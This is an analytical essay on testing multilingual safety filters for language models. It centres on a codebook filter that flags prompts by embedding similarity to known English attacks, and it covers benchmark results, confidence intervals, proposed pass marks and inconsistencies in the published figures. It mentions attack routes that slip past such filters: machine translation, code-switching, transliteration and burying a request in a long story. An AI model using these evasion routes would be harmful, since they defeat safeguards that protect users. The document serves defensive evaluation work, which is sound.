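Passing a test in one set of languages is weak evidence that a filter works in others. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 spoken languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A deployer should test the filter in the languages its customers use and in a few they don't, since an attacker can use any language the target model understands.

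The harmless prompts must be in the same languages as the attacks, unlike those in Ganguly and colleagues' test. Many should also touch on sensitive subjects, as when a parent asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child. *How I Aligned Your Model* pairs harmful prompts with harmless counterparts for this purpose. Cohere's testers translated an English set of harmless prompts into each language, then had annotators refine the translations and add more natural prompts. The test should also include ordinary queries as a separate group, because they make up most of the traffic.

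MultiJail is a sensible starting point for comparing languages. Its requests are the same in every language, so differences in subject matter can't explain why a filter does worse in Thai than in Italian. But all its requests are unsafe, so a tester has to find harmless prompts elsewhere. It also contains mistranslations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing dataset fully combines native authorship with comparability across languages.

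The tester therefore needs at least two kinds of attack. Machine-translated prompts imitate an attacker who pastes an English request into a translation tool, while natively written prompts imitate one who speaks the language, and may involve local slang, places or grievances. *How I Aligned Your Model* found that prompts adapted to the local culture exposed failures that translated prompts missed.

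The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark of July 2026 is one possible source of native-language attacks. Tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* reports that participants in a public contest supplied the tests in languages including Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. A third of the tests are in Swahili, and only 3.3 percent, or about 140, are in Amharic. All the tests are attacks, so they can't measure false positives.

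Translated prompts need checking before they are counted. *Who Pays More for Safety?* combined automatic estimates of translation quality with native speakers' ratings of 50 prompts per language for natural phrasing and faithfulness to the original. A small firm may not be able to afford this for every language, but it could pay a speaker to read the translated prompts the filter missed and check whether they are still attacks.

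Some attackers will mix languages within a prompt. *Minionese*, a benchmark of 18 languages, tests ordinary translation separately from code-switching (moving between languages), transliteration (writing a language in another script) and translationese (the stilted wording typical of translations). Each produced a different pattern of failures, and code-switching remained effective even in the languages with the fewest resources. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) also considers which part of a prompt is in which language. An English role-play containing a Swahili request is a different test from the reverse.

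Finally, the test attacks must come from a source unrelated to the filter's own. A codebook will match prompts from the collection it was built from, and a guard model may have been trained on a popular public benchmark. Aziz and colleagues built their classifiers from one dataset and tested them on MultiJail and an Indonesian set. Without fresh examples, one classifier for Llama had a balanced accuracy of 0.653 and 0.560. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless prompts passed, and 0.5 is chance. Where a guard's training data are unknown, prompts published after its release are the safest choice.

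### How many prompts are enough

A tester who sees one false alarm among 100 harmless prompts might report a false-positive rate of 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.4 percent. On 999,000 harmless queries, those limits correspond to roughly 250 and more than 54,000 false alarms.

Showing that a filter has a low false alarm rate takes many harmless prompts. About 300 with no false alarms would give 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent. If the filter does make mistakes, the tester needs more prompts. Ten false alarms in 2,000, for example, give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.92 percent. Measuring the catch rate takes fewer prompts, because a deployer rarely cares about a fraction of a percentage point. If the filter catches 85 of 100 attacks, the interval is about 76 to 91 percent. At the same catch rate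 on MultiJail's 315 prompts, it would be about 81 to 89 percent.

Small samples also produce false rankings of languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 75 harmful prompts in English and five other languages. Outside English, the rate of unsafe answers ranged from 6.7 percent in Tagalog to 10.7 percent in Swahili and Bengali, a difference of only three answers out of 75. The difference between English and the other languages is better supported, because the model gave no unsafe answers in 75 tries in English and 35 in 375 tries across the other languages.

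Those 375 tries are translations of the same 75 prompts, so they carry less information than 375 unrelated prompts would. A single prompt can also distort a result badly. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test contained 1,220 agent actions but only 58 different user requests, and translating one request into Turkish raised the share of its associated actions that a guard blocked from 12 to 92 percent. They therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole agent runs, which keeps related actions together. Someone testing prompts should likewise keep all the translations and rewordings of a request together.

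### Pass marks

The thresholds below are proposals, and a deployer with unusual traffic could reasonably choose others. The 1 percent limit for ordinary queries is already generous if only one query in a thousand is an attack. Sensitive queries get a looser limit because they are harder to judge and usually less common, but people who ask about overdoses or abuse may urgently need an answer.

- One threshold, fixed before the test, applies to every language. Filters that return only a verdict use the same settings throughout.
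- In every language tested, the filter blocks at most 1 percent of ordinary harmless queries and at most 5 percent of harmless queries on sensitive subjects.
- In every language tested, it catches at least 80 percent of attacks from an unrelated source, with no language more than 10 points below English. Natively written, machine-translated and mixed-language attacks each have to reach 80 percent.
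- The filter at least halves the number of harmful answers in every language, counting all the attacks sent.
- Each language has at least 2,000 ordinary harmless queries, 300 sensitive ones and 300 attacks of each kind. With fewer, the filter has neither passed nor failed in that language.

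## Building a filter from a list of known English attacks

The codebook filter of Alanova and colleagues blocks any query whose embedding is close enough to that of a stored English attack. It has no rules for Russian or Arabic, so it works across languages only if the embedding model gives a Russian attack nearly the same embedding as its English equivalent.

### How a model learns to match translations

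The main version of the filter uses the embedding model BGE-M3. In *M3-Embedding*, its developers Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe further training a general multilingual text model on 1.2 billion pairs of related texts in 194 languages. Some pairs were in one language, such as a title and the article below it. Others were translations of each other, which taught the model to place different languages in one shared space.

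The method is called contrastive training. The model receives a text q, its partner p\* and a set of other texts, and computes the similarity s between q and each of them. The training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss:

loss = −log [ exp(s(q, p\*)/T) / Σ exp(s(q, p)/T) ]

The sum includes the partner and all the other texts, and T is a fixed number that sets how much differences in similarity affect the fraction. Suppose T is 0.1, and an English question has a similarity of 0.5 to its Russian translation and 0.4 to each of two unrelated Russian sentences. The fraction is then 0.58 and the loss is 0.55. If training raises the first similarity to 0.8 and lowers the other two to 0.3, the fraction rises to 0.99 and the loss falls to 0.01.

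The model learns which texts belong together, such as a request and its translation. The training doesn't address harm, so the model learns to match a request for a bomb recipe with its translation just as it would a request for a cake recipe.

The loss also depends only on differences between similarities. Adding 0.1 to every similarity for a given query multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the loss doesn't change. Training therefore pushes a Swahili question closer to its English translation than to other English sentences, but it doesn't directly push that similarity to the level a Russian question would reach. A filter with one threshold for all languages needs those levels to match.

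### The list and the score

Alanova and colleagues kept 13,811 of their 15,237 English prompts after cleaning the list and checking it with two guard models, Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M and Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B.

A prompt was kept if at least one guard flagged it, so the check is only as strict as the guard that flags more. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) found in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* that Meta's guard wrongly flagged between 2 and 51 percent of harmless prompts, depending on the test set. Some harmless prompts that the original dataset mislabelled may therefore have stayed in the list. Even one could make the filter block harmless queries, because it blocks any query that is close enough to a single entry.

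BGE-M3 turns each entry into 1,024 numbers, which define an arrow in a space with 1,024 dimensions, and scales the arrow to length 1. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows, is the usual measure of how alike they are. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For arrows of length 1, it equals the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in each matching position and adding up the results.

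If f(x) is the embedding of query x and C is the set of stored embeddings, the score and the rule are:

s(x) = max over c in C of f(x) · c

block x if s(x) ≥ τ

Here τ is the threshold. A toy version with two dimensions instead of 1,024, and two list entries at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), gives these scores:

| Query | Embedding | Similarity to (1, 0) | Similarity to (0.8, 0.6) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
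| Attack | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Harmless query on the same subject | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Harmless query on another subject | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Alanova and colleagues propose a threshold of 0.66 for every language. At that threshold, the filter blocks both the attack and the harmless query on the same subject. A threshold of 0.9 would separate the two here. With real prompts, the scores of attacks and harmless queries overlap, so the filter makes some mistakes at any threshold.

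### Subject, wording and intent

The harmless query in the second row might be from a tenant who has lost her key and asks how a locksmith opens a front door. If the list contains a burglar's question about opening a front door, the two texts share their subject and many of their words, and their different purposes may show in only a few words. Cosine similarity combines everything the embedding represents about a text into one number, and intent is only a small part of that. For the same reason, an attack on a subject missing from the list can get a low score even if it is plainly harmful.

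Embedding models struggle even with differences in plain meaning. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested them on pairs of nearly identical English sentences, such as "The doctor believes the treatment works" and a version in which the doctor doesn't believe it. A model was right if it rated the original sentence as more similar than the altered one to a translation of the original in another language. Guessing would be right half the time. LaBSE, an older model built for matching translations, was right 88 percent of the time on average across three collections of texts, the second-best result among the models tested.

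The models detected an added "not" more reliably than a swap of who did what to whom. A filter needs to detect such swaps, because "How do I stop my ex from reading my messages?" and "How do I read my ex's messages?" should be treated differently. Accuracy also fell by about 15 percent when the altered sentence was part of a paragraph instead of standing alone. A filter may therefore miss jailbreak attempts that bury a short request in a long story.

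*Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness. The researchers gave each model a sentence and had it pick the English translation from a pool of candidates. In 80 widely covered languages, multilingual-e5-large chose wrongly 0.3 percent of the time. When they added English sentences that closely resembled the right answer to the pool, the error rate rose to 22.3 percent.

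Neither experiment used jailbreak attempts, and changing a text's meaning doesn't always change how harmful it is. But given both results, an off-the-shelf embedding is unlikely to reliably separate a dangerous question from a harmless one in similar words.

### Why a longer list blocks more of everything

An obvious remedy for missed attacks is to add them to the list. If C is the old list and D the set of new entries, the new score is

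s_new(x) = max( s_old(x), max over d in D of f(x) · d ) ≥ s_old(x)

Adding attacks to the list cannot lower any query's score. At a fixed threshold, the longer list blocks every query the shorter one blocked, and perhaps others. So the catch rate and the false-positive rate can only rise or stay the same.

In the toy example, adding a third attack at (0, 1) to the list leaves the attack's score at 0.96 but raises the score of the harmless query on the same subject from 0.80 to 0.96, so no threshold can separate them.

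Alanova and colleagues measured the effect by running the filter with parts of the list. These are the English results on Benchmark 1, a test set from the same public dataset as the list:

| Share of the list used | Catch rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94.8% | 63.2% |
| 50% | 96.4% | 71.0% |
| 75% | 97.1% | 73.7% |
| 100% | 98.1% | 80.1% |

Using the whole list instead of a quarter of it raised the catch rate by 3.4 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 17.0. If one query in a thousand is an attack, the full list blocks about 5,000 more harmless queries for each extra attack it catches.

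Alanova and colleagues don't state the threshold for this test, but the results fit a value of about 0.66. With the full list, the filter caught 69.9 percent of the attacks they had translated into Arabic with M2M100, an open translation model. It caught 71.0 percent of them in a separate test at a threshold of 0.659. If the threshold was about 0.66, the threshold they propose for every language would block roughly four in five harmless English prompts on Benchmark 1.

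Longer lists may be more useful than they appear from the English figures, because a quarter of the list was enough to catch nearly 95 percent of those attacks, which left few more to catch. With the Arabic prompts, the full list raised the catch rate from 52.0 to 69.9 percent and the false-positive rate from 15.6 to 29.0 percent. On Benchmark 2 in English, where many attacks follow familiar templates, the catch rate rose from 82.4 to 94.0 percent, while the false-positive rate rose only from 0.7 to 1.8 percent.

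A deployer who lengthens the list can also raise the threshold until the false-positive rate returns to its old level. The longer list is better only if the filter then catches a larger share of attacks than before. Alanova and colleagues don't report that comparison, so their experiment shows that adding entries at a fixed threshold increases false positives, but not which list length is best.

The proof also reveals a problem in the results for translated prompts on Benchmark 2. Using the full list instead of three-quarters of it appears to lower the catch rate in four of the six translated sets and the false-positive rate in five. That can't happen at a fixed threshold, because the full list contains every entry in the shorter one. Five of the six full-list results match those the team reports elsewhere for a threshold of 0.70, so the team probably used a different threshold for the shorter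 lists.

Many entries on the list seem to match the same prompts. The false-positive rate in the table rose from 63 percent with a quarter of the list to 80 percent with all of it. If each quarter had matched harmless prompts independently, the rate would have reached about 98 percent, since 1 − (1 − 0.632)⁴ ≈ 0.98. A deployer could probably drop many near-paraphrases without losing much coverage.

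Doing so would hardly make the filter faster. The full list holds 13,811 × 1,024 numbers, or about 14 million, which take up about 57 MB at four bytes each. Comparing a query with every entry takes one multiplication per number, which an ordinary processor can do in milliseconds. Computing the query's embedding takes far longer. A model that uses 300 million weights for every token needs 15 billion multiplications for a query of 50 tokens, about a thousand times as many as the comparison.

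### Earlier detectors built on embeddings

Comparing prompts with stored attacks was already an established technique, used by the open-source security tool Vigil, for example, when Galinkin and Sablotny at NVIDIA tested it against trained classifiers in 2024. But they stored harmless prompts as well as jailbreaks, and labelled each query according to its nearest neighbours.

Adding harmless prompts to the list would solve the problem in the toy example. If the list included (0, 1) as a harmless prompt, the harmless query on the same subject would be closer to it (0.96) than to any attack (0.80), and would pass. The attack would still be closest to another attack. Adding harmless prompts can therefore reduce false alarms, while adding attacks cannot. Public datasets contain plenty of harmless prompts, so a deployer could add them without collecting new data.

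Galinkin and Sablotny's best lookup, which used only the nearest neighbour, still wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of harmless prompts and missed 12.0 percent of jailbreaks. They also trained classifiers on frozen embeddings, leaving the embedding model unchanged. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It wrongly flagged 0.9 percent of harmless prompts but missed 21.9 percent of jailbreaks. On ToxicChat, a different collection, it missed 81.3 percent. It missed 4.4 percent on JailbreakHub, but those prompts come from the same earlier study as most of the classifier's training data.

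Other results from this line of work are mixed. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024) also got its best result from a random forest, with an AUC of 0.764, but its embedding plots showed no clear separation between malicious and harmless prompts. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), the best detector of known jailbreaks was a BERT language model fine-tuned for the task, so its embeddings were no longer frozen.

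*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) suggests why plain similarity falls short. Its detector measures a prompt's distance from prototypes, which are points that represent groups of typical prompts. It was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than a trained classifier on two test sets and 1.8 points less accurate on a third. But the researchers had first fine-tuned the embedding model to move harmful and harmless prompts apart. A simple distance rule can evidently work well if the embedding model has learned to represent harm. BGE-M3's developers didn't train it to do this. A small firm can't do this training itself, but it could download such a model if someone released one that worked in its customers' languages.

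### Choosing an embedding model

Alanova and colleagues also ran their filter with multilingual-e5-large and jina-embeddings-v3. A deployer who switches models has to choose a new threshold, because scores are on a different scale for each model. To block no more than 1 percent of harmless English prompts on Benchmark 2, the threshold had to be about 0.68 with BGE-M3, 0.72 with the jina model and 0.87 with e5. A threshold of 0.68 would make the e5 version useless, because even 0.80 blocked 98 percent of harmless English prompts on Benchmark 4.

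The models also differ in how much text they accept. BGE-M3 takes up to 8,192 tokens, but Chen and colleagues list a limit of 512 for multilingual-e5-large. A deployer using e5 would have to split longer prompts and check each piece, or the filter would ignore any text past the limit.

For low-resource languages, the best evidence in BGE-M3's favour comes from its developers, Chen and colleagues. They used questions in 25 languages and language variants to search English Wikipedia, and counted how often the first 100 results included a passage with the answer. BGE-M3 averaged 75.1 percent and multilingual-e5-large 70.9 percent. The gap was much larger in Khmer, at 68.6 against 28.1 percent. But the test included no language from sub-Saharan Africa. They tested Swahili and Yoruba separately, with good results, but each question was in the same language as the passages searched, whereas a codebook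 has to match Swahili with English. They also warn that uneven training data may make the model better in some languages than in others.

Janeiro and colleagues cover far more languages, though not BGE-M3 or jina-embeddings-v3. The table gives the share of sentences for which each model picked the wrong English translation from ordinary candidates:

| Model | 80 widely covered languages | 201 languages | 38 languages (AfroMT) | 1,560 languages (Bible verses) |
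|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.3% | 7.5% | 29.9% | 72.4% |
| LaBSE | 1.1% | 10.2% | 56.1% | 80.3% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 9.0% | 24.3% | 60.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 13.3% | 27.0% | 65.5% | 85.4% |
| OmniSONAR | 0.1% | 0.7% | 22.3% | 3.9% |

EmbeddingGemma, from Google, and Qwen3-Embedding both date from 2025 but do worse here than the older e5 model. OmniSONAR, which Janeiro and colleagues built at Meta and trained on about 4,200 language varieties, is the exception. It does very well on the Bible verses, but it still chose the wrong match for more than a fifth of the sentences in AfroMT, a test set of African languages. These error rates don't directly measure how many attacks a filter would miss, because a filter that matches a Swahili or Amharic attack with the wrong English sentence may still block the attack if that sentence is also in the list.

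Michail and colleagues did include BGE-M3 and the jina models. In six written varieties of Romansh, a language with about 60,000 speakers in Switzerland, BGE-M3 ranked the true sentence above the altered one 74 to 78 percent of the time. The instruction-tuned version of e5-large did so 78 to 81 percent of the time, and jina-embeddings-v3 65 to 71 percent. The two newer jina-embeddings-v5 models, from 2026, scored slightly lower than v3. Larger models weren't reliably better either. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding ranked below LaBSE. Accuracy was higher for languages with more text in a large web collection that several of the models' developers had used for training.

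How embedding models rank also depends on the task. LaBSE did better than BGE-M3 in all six Romansh varieties, but BGE-M3 did better at matching social-media posts with fact-checks in *MultiMind at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025). That task is arguably closer to the filter's, since a post and a fact-check may express the same claim in different words. Translating the posts into English first worked even better, especially for Thai.

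A model can be ruled out if its official language list omits a needed language, but the list is a poor guide to how well the model handles the languages on it. BGE-M3 supports all 12 Indian languages in *One Instruction Does Not Fit All* (2026), and the instruction-tuned e5-large supports all but Assamese.

All these tests check whether the right English text ranks above the wrong ones. Michail and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't assess absolute similarity, which a threshold depends on. A model could match every Swahili sentence with its English translation and still score Swahili attacks too low for the filter to block them.

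BGE-M3 is a reasonable first choice, given its Khmer results and its capacity for long prompts, but a deployer should check it in each language before building the filter. One simple check for Swahili, for example, is to machine-translate a few hundred list entries and compute their scores. This is about the easiest test the filter could face, because the list contains the English original of each translation. If many of the translations are still attacks but score below the threshold, the filter won't protect Swahili users, and the deployer can drop it without further testing.

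## What the English-codebook filter caught and missed

In April 2026, Alanova and colleagues reported how well the codebook filter works in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. They translated unsafe and harmless English prompts into the other three languages with Google Translate and M2M100, a small open model. They left the translations uncorrected, as an attacker using a translation tool probably would. Each prompt therefore had seven versions, one in English and six translated, and the harmless prompts let the team measure false positives in every language.

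The team ran the filter with three embedding models (BGE-M3, multilingual-e5-large and jina-embeddings-v3) on four public test sets. In a second experiment, they sent the unsafe prompts to three target models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo), with and without the filter, and counted the harmful answers.

### What the test sets contain

Benchmark 1 comes from the same public dataset as the codebook, so it should be an easy test. HiddenLayer, a security firm that develops its own detector, recommends the dataset in its review *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) and describes the dataset's three labels: harmless text, prompt injections and direct requests for something harmful.

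The codebook may cover only part of that range. The dataset has 32,029 unsafe prompts and its test portion has only 10,000 rows, so at least 22,000 unsafe prompts were available for the codebook. Alanova and colleagues started with 15,237 and don't explain how they chose them. If they took mostly injections, for example, the codebook would contain little that resembles a direct harmful request.

Benchmark 2 has 7,150 harmless prompts and 3,150 unsafe ones, and many of the unsafe prompts follow familiar jailbreak templates. HiddenLayer's review warns that public attack collections become outdated because they contain too many weak variants of old jailbreaks, which make detectors look better than they are. The review doesn't assess Benchmark 2 itself.

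Benchmark 3 consists of the 200 prompts that Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) wrote or gathered from earlier collections for *JailbreakBench*. Half are undisguised harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. A filter that recognises topics but not intentions will do badly on this benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that some of the harmless requests are borderline, and that companies might disagree about whether a model should answer them.

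Benchmark 4 is an NVIDIA dataset built from existing collections of human prompts (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025, *AEGIS2.0*). Its 12 main hazard categories include profanity and harassment, which a list of jailbreaks may barely cover.

The labels in Benchmark 4 also limit how well any filter can score. At least three annotators judged each conversation as a whole, and they agreed about 74 percent of the time. Ghosh and colleagues used the verdict on each conversation as the label for its prompt, reasoning that a prompt that draws a harmful answer deserves the label "unsafe". But a filter that receives only the prompt has no access to the model's answer, so some of its "misses" may be prompts that most people would consider safe.

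### One success in four

The table gives the share of attacks that the filter caught with BGE-M3 when limited to blocking at most 1 percent of harmless prompts. In cells with two figures, the first is for M2M100's translations and the second is for Google's.

| Test set | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 25.6% | 22.2% / 22.2% | 21.6% / 22.8% | 20.1% / 21.1% |
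| Benchmark 2 | 91.9% | 82.9% / 85.3% | 80.1% / 87.7% | 78.5% / 82.3% |
| Benchmark 3 | 23.0% | 14.0% / 18.0% | 17.0% / 21.0% | 17.0% / 21.0% |
| Benchmark 4 | 3.3% | 5.2% / 5.8% | 4.5% / 5.3% | 6.1% / 6.4% |

The filter does well only on Benchmark 2. The pass marks proposed earlier require it to catch 80 percent of attacks in every language and stay within 10 points of its English result. On Benchmark 2, it meets both marks with Google's translations but narrowly misses them with M2M100's, where it caught 78.5 percent of the Arabic attacks and its Chinese result was 11.8 points below English.

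Alanova and colleagues conclude that the filter works on Benchmarks 1 and 2, where attacks follow known patterns, and fails on Benchmarks 3 and 4, where they are more varied. The AUC partly supports this division, at 0.77 to 0.83 on Benchmark 1 and 0.59 to 0.63 on Benchmark 4. At the 1 percent limit, though, Benchmark 1 belongs with the failures, because the filter missed about three-quarters of its English attacks, a similar share to Benchmark 3. In their conclusion, they write that the filter catches 78 to 92 percent of attacks on "curated benchmarks", but those figures come from Benchmark 2 alone.

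The catch rate varied much less with language than with the choice of test set. Translating an attack from English into Arabic lowered it by at most 13.4 points on Benchmark 2 and 5.5 on Benchmark 1, whereas the English catch rate differed by almost 89 points between Benchmarks 2 and 4. On Benchmark 4, the filter caught slightly more attacks in every translation than in English. BGE-M3 seems to match translations in these three languages with English well enough. The filter mostly fails because similarity to a known attack is a poor sign of harm, even in English.

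Translation quality has a small but consistent effect. The filter caught a larger share of Google's translations than of M2M100's in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the same share in the other. A better translation presumably keeps more of the original meaning, so its embedding stays closer to the English attack.

These catch rates are a best case, because the team apparently fitted the thresholds to the test prompts, which a deployer bound by the three conditions can't do. The paper describes choosing the thresholds on a held-out part of the dataset behind Benchmark 1, which would produce one threshold per language for all the test sets. But for Russian with M2M100, the threshold was 0.657 on Benchmark 2, 0.776 on Benchmark 3 and 0.737 on Benchmark 4, and the false-positive rate was 0.9 or 1.0 percent each time.

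The Benchmark 3 figures are also imprecise. With only 100 harmless prompts, a 1 percent limit allows the filter to block at most one of them. Its catch rate was 23 percent in English (95 percent confidence interval about 15 to 32 percent) and 14 percent in M2M100's Russian translation (about 8 to 22 percent), so this difference between languages could be due to chance.

### Other embedding models

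Switching to another embedding model doesn't make the filter reliable. On Benchmark 4, none of the three models caught more than 7.3 percent of attacks in any language at the 1 percent limit. The jina model did better than BGE-M3 in all seven versions of Benchmark 2, where it caught 91.3 percent of the attacks that Google had translated into Chinese. On Benchmark 1, it caught only 7 to 12 percent, less than half as many as BGE-M3 in every version.

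The e5 model had the best English result on Benchmark 2, at 95.2 percent, but it was weak in Chinese. On Benchmark 1 it caught 4.8 percent of M2M100's Chinese attacks, compared with 21.6 percent for BGE-M3. On Google's Chinese version of Benchmark 4, its AUC was 0.51, which is hardly better than guessing.

A deployer who chose a model by AUC would have picked the wrong one in some cases. On Google's Arabic version of Benchmark 3, e5 has a higher AUC than BGE-M3 (0.734 against 0.704), but at the 1 percent limit e5 caught 5 of the 100 attacks and BGE-M3 caught 21. The e5 model evidently gave a few harmless prompts very high scores.

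BGE-M3 is therefore still the most sensible choice of the three for a deployer who doesn't know what attacks to expect. A deployer who expects mostly old templates could reasonably prefer the jina model.

### One threshold of 0.66

A filter without language-specific tuning needs a single threshold, and Alanova and colleagues propose 0.66. The table compares this with the threshold each test set needs to stay near the 1 percent limit. The last two columns give the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless prompts blocked at about 0.66. For Benchmarks 1, 3 and 4, these figures come from the team's runs with the full list. The paper doesn't state the threshold for those runs, but the results are consistent with 0.66. The figures for the translations of Benchmark 2 are estimates from nearby thresholds.

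| Test set | Threshold for about 1% false positives | English: caught / harmless blocked | Translations: caught / harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 0.73–0.79 | 98% / 80% | 70–91% / 29–55% |
| Benchmark 2 | 0.66–0.68 | 94% / 2% | about 78–88% / about 1% |
| Benchmark 3 | 0.74–0.81 | 80% / 55% | 48–70% / 32–46% |
| Benchmark 4 | 0.73–0.81 | 29% / 12% | 20–26% / 7–10% |

The threshold suits only Benchmark 2. In the English column, the filter fails on the other sets for different reasons. On Benchmark 1, nearly every attack resembles something in the list, but so do four in five harmless prompts. On Benchmark 3, the filter blocks more than half of the harmless prompts, which cover the same topics as the attacks. On Benchmark 4, most attacks resemble nothing in the list.

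Lowering the threshold would catch more of the attacks on Benchmark 4 but would also block many harmless prompts. At 0.619, the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error there, the filter catches half of the English attacks and blocks 29 percent of the harmless English prompts.

Raising the threshold to about 0.81 would keep false positives near 1 percent on all four sets. But even at 0.70 the filter catches only 69 to 77 percent of the translated attacks on Benchmark 2, and at 0.81 it would catch fewer. The filter's one good result depends on a threshold that blocks far too many harmless prompts on the other sets.

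Alanova and colleagues report that they calibrated the 0.66 threshold on English validation prompts. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because those prompts come from the dataset behind Benchmark 1, where English needs a threshold of about 0.79. They also say that 0.66 keeps false positives within the strict limit in most of the 24 translated settings, but the figures in the table show that at most six can meet the limit, all on Benchmark 2.

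A single threshold also affects users unequally. Translation tends to lower the scores of both attacks and harmless prompts. At a threshold of 0.66, the filter therefore blocks harmless English prompts more often than translated ones on every test set, and it misses translated attacks more often than English ones.

### Harmful answers prevented, and the price

In the experiment with target models, Alanova and colleagues report that the filter cut successful attacks by an average of 96.2 percent on Benchmark 1, 50.0 percent on Benchmark 2, 43.7 percent on Benchmark 3 and 18.6 percent on Benchmark 4. Except on Benchmark 2, these cuts look much larger than the catch rates at the 1 percent limit. A filter that catches 3 to 6 percent of attacks is unlikely to prevent 19 percent of harmful answers.

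The paper doesn't state how many harmless prompts the filter blocked in this experiment, but its tables contain enough to work that out. They give the number of attacks that succeeded despite the filter and the success rate among the attacks that passed it, so

attacks that passed = successes after filtering / success rate among passed attacks

For M2M100's Russian version of Benchmark 3 with Qwen3-4B, 18 attacks succeeded after filtering, or 42.9 percent of those that passed the filter. So 42 of the 100 attacks passed (18 / 0.429), and the filter caught 58 percent. A separate table on list length also shows the full list catching 58 percent of these attacks, and blocking 36 percent of the harmless prompts.

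The next table repeats this arithmetic for the attacks on Qwen3-4B that were translated into Russian with M2M100, in all four sets. The last two columns are the paper's own results for the full list.

| Test set | Successes before → after | Attacks that passed | Implied catch rate | Full list: catch rate | Full list: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 214 → 5 | 8 of 500 | 98.4% | 81.6% | 43.9% |
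| Benchmark 2 | 94 → 44 | 142 of 500 | 71.6% | 70.9% | 0.1% |
| Benchmark 3 | 41 → 18 | 42 of 100 | 58.0% | 58.0% | 36.0% |
| Benchmark 4 | 119 → 92 | 393 of 500 | 21.4% | 21.3% | 7.5% |

On Benchmark 3 the two catch rates agree exactly for all six translations, so the settings were very likely the same. The filter therefore roughly halved the harmful answers there while blocking 32 to 46 percent of the harmless prompts. On Benchmark 4 the rates agree to within two points, and the filter blocked 7 to 10 percent of the harmless translated prompts. If real traffic looked like Benchmark 4 in Russian and one query in a thousand were an attack, the filter would block about 350 harmless queries for every attack it blocked.

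The best result is again on Benchmark 2, where the filter cut Qwen3-4B's harmful answers in Russian by 53 percent and blocked only about one harmless prompt in a thousand. A deployer whose attackers use well-known templates would benefit from that. However, the translated results on Benchmark 2 fit a threshold of 0.70, while the English results fit about 0.66 on Benchmark 2 and about 0.71 on Benchmark 3. So this experiment doesn't test a single threshold for every language either.

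The Benchmark 1 result, the most impressive of the four, doesn't match any setting in the paper. It implies that the filter caught 97 to 99 percent of translated attacks, but the filter caught only 20 to 23 percent at the 1 percent limit and 70 to 91 percent with the full list and a threshold of about 0.66. The team may have used a still lower threshold, but then the filter would have blocked at least 29 to 55 percent of the harmless prompts. Or the 500 attacks may have included prompts from the codebook, so that the test measured whether the filter recognises translations of its own entries. Under either explanation, the 96.2 percent reduction wouldn't be evidence that the filter works on new attacks.

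The same arithmetic shows that the attacks the filter missed were more likely to succeed than the ones it blocked. On Benchmark 2, 31 percent of the Russian attacks that passed the filter succeeded against Qwen3-4B. Of the 358 it blocked, 50, or 14 percent, had succeeded without the filter. Across all six translated versions, the rates were about 21 percent for the missed attacks and 9 percent for the blocked ones. On Benchmark 3, they were about 35 and 22 percent.

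The attacks the filter misses are more dangerous than the ones it stops, which is why it can catch 72 percent of the Russian attacks on Benchmark 2 but prevent only 53 percent of the harmful answers. A likely reason is that the target model's developers had also seen the familiar templates and trained the model to refuse them. A newer target model might refuse even more of these templates without the filter, leaving fewer harmful answers for the filter to prevent.

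### Errors in the published figures

Several of the paper's tables contradict each other, and the attack counts are the least reliable part. For GPT-3.5-turbo without a filter, the number of successful Russian attacks is the same for both translation systems on all four test sets (92, 41, 25 and 37), and the Chinese counts also match (76, 31, 34 and 34). Since the two systems produce different prompts, eight exact matches can't plausibly be coincidence. On Benchmark 4, five of the seven rows for Llama repeat Qwen3-4B's counts exactly. A sixth, for Arabic with M2M100, also has the same count as Qwen3-4B (60 successes), but the success rate beside it fits a count of 91.

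Someone appears to have copied rows from one model or translation system to another. If so, the experiment has fewer independent results than you would expect from three targets, and the agreement between targets is weak evidence that the filter helps them equally.

The published average cuts don't match the rows they summarize either. Averaging the 21 model-language combinations for each benchmark gives 97.5, 63.0, 50.8 and 24.5 percent, all higher than the published figures. Correcting the averages would make the filter look better but wouldn't change the number of harmless prompts it blocked.

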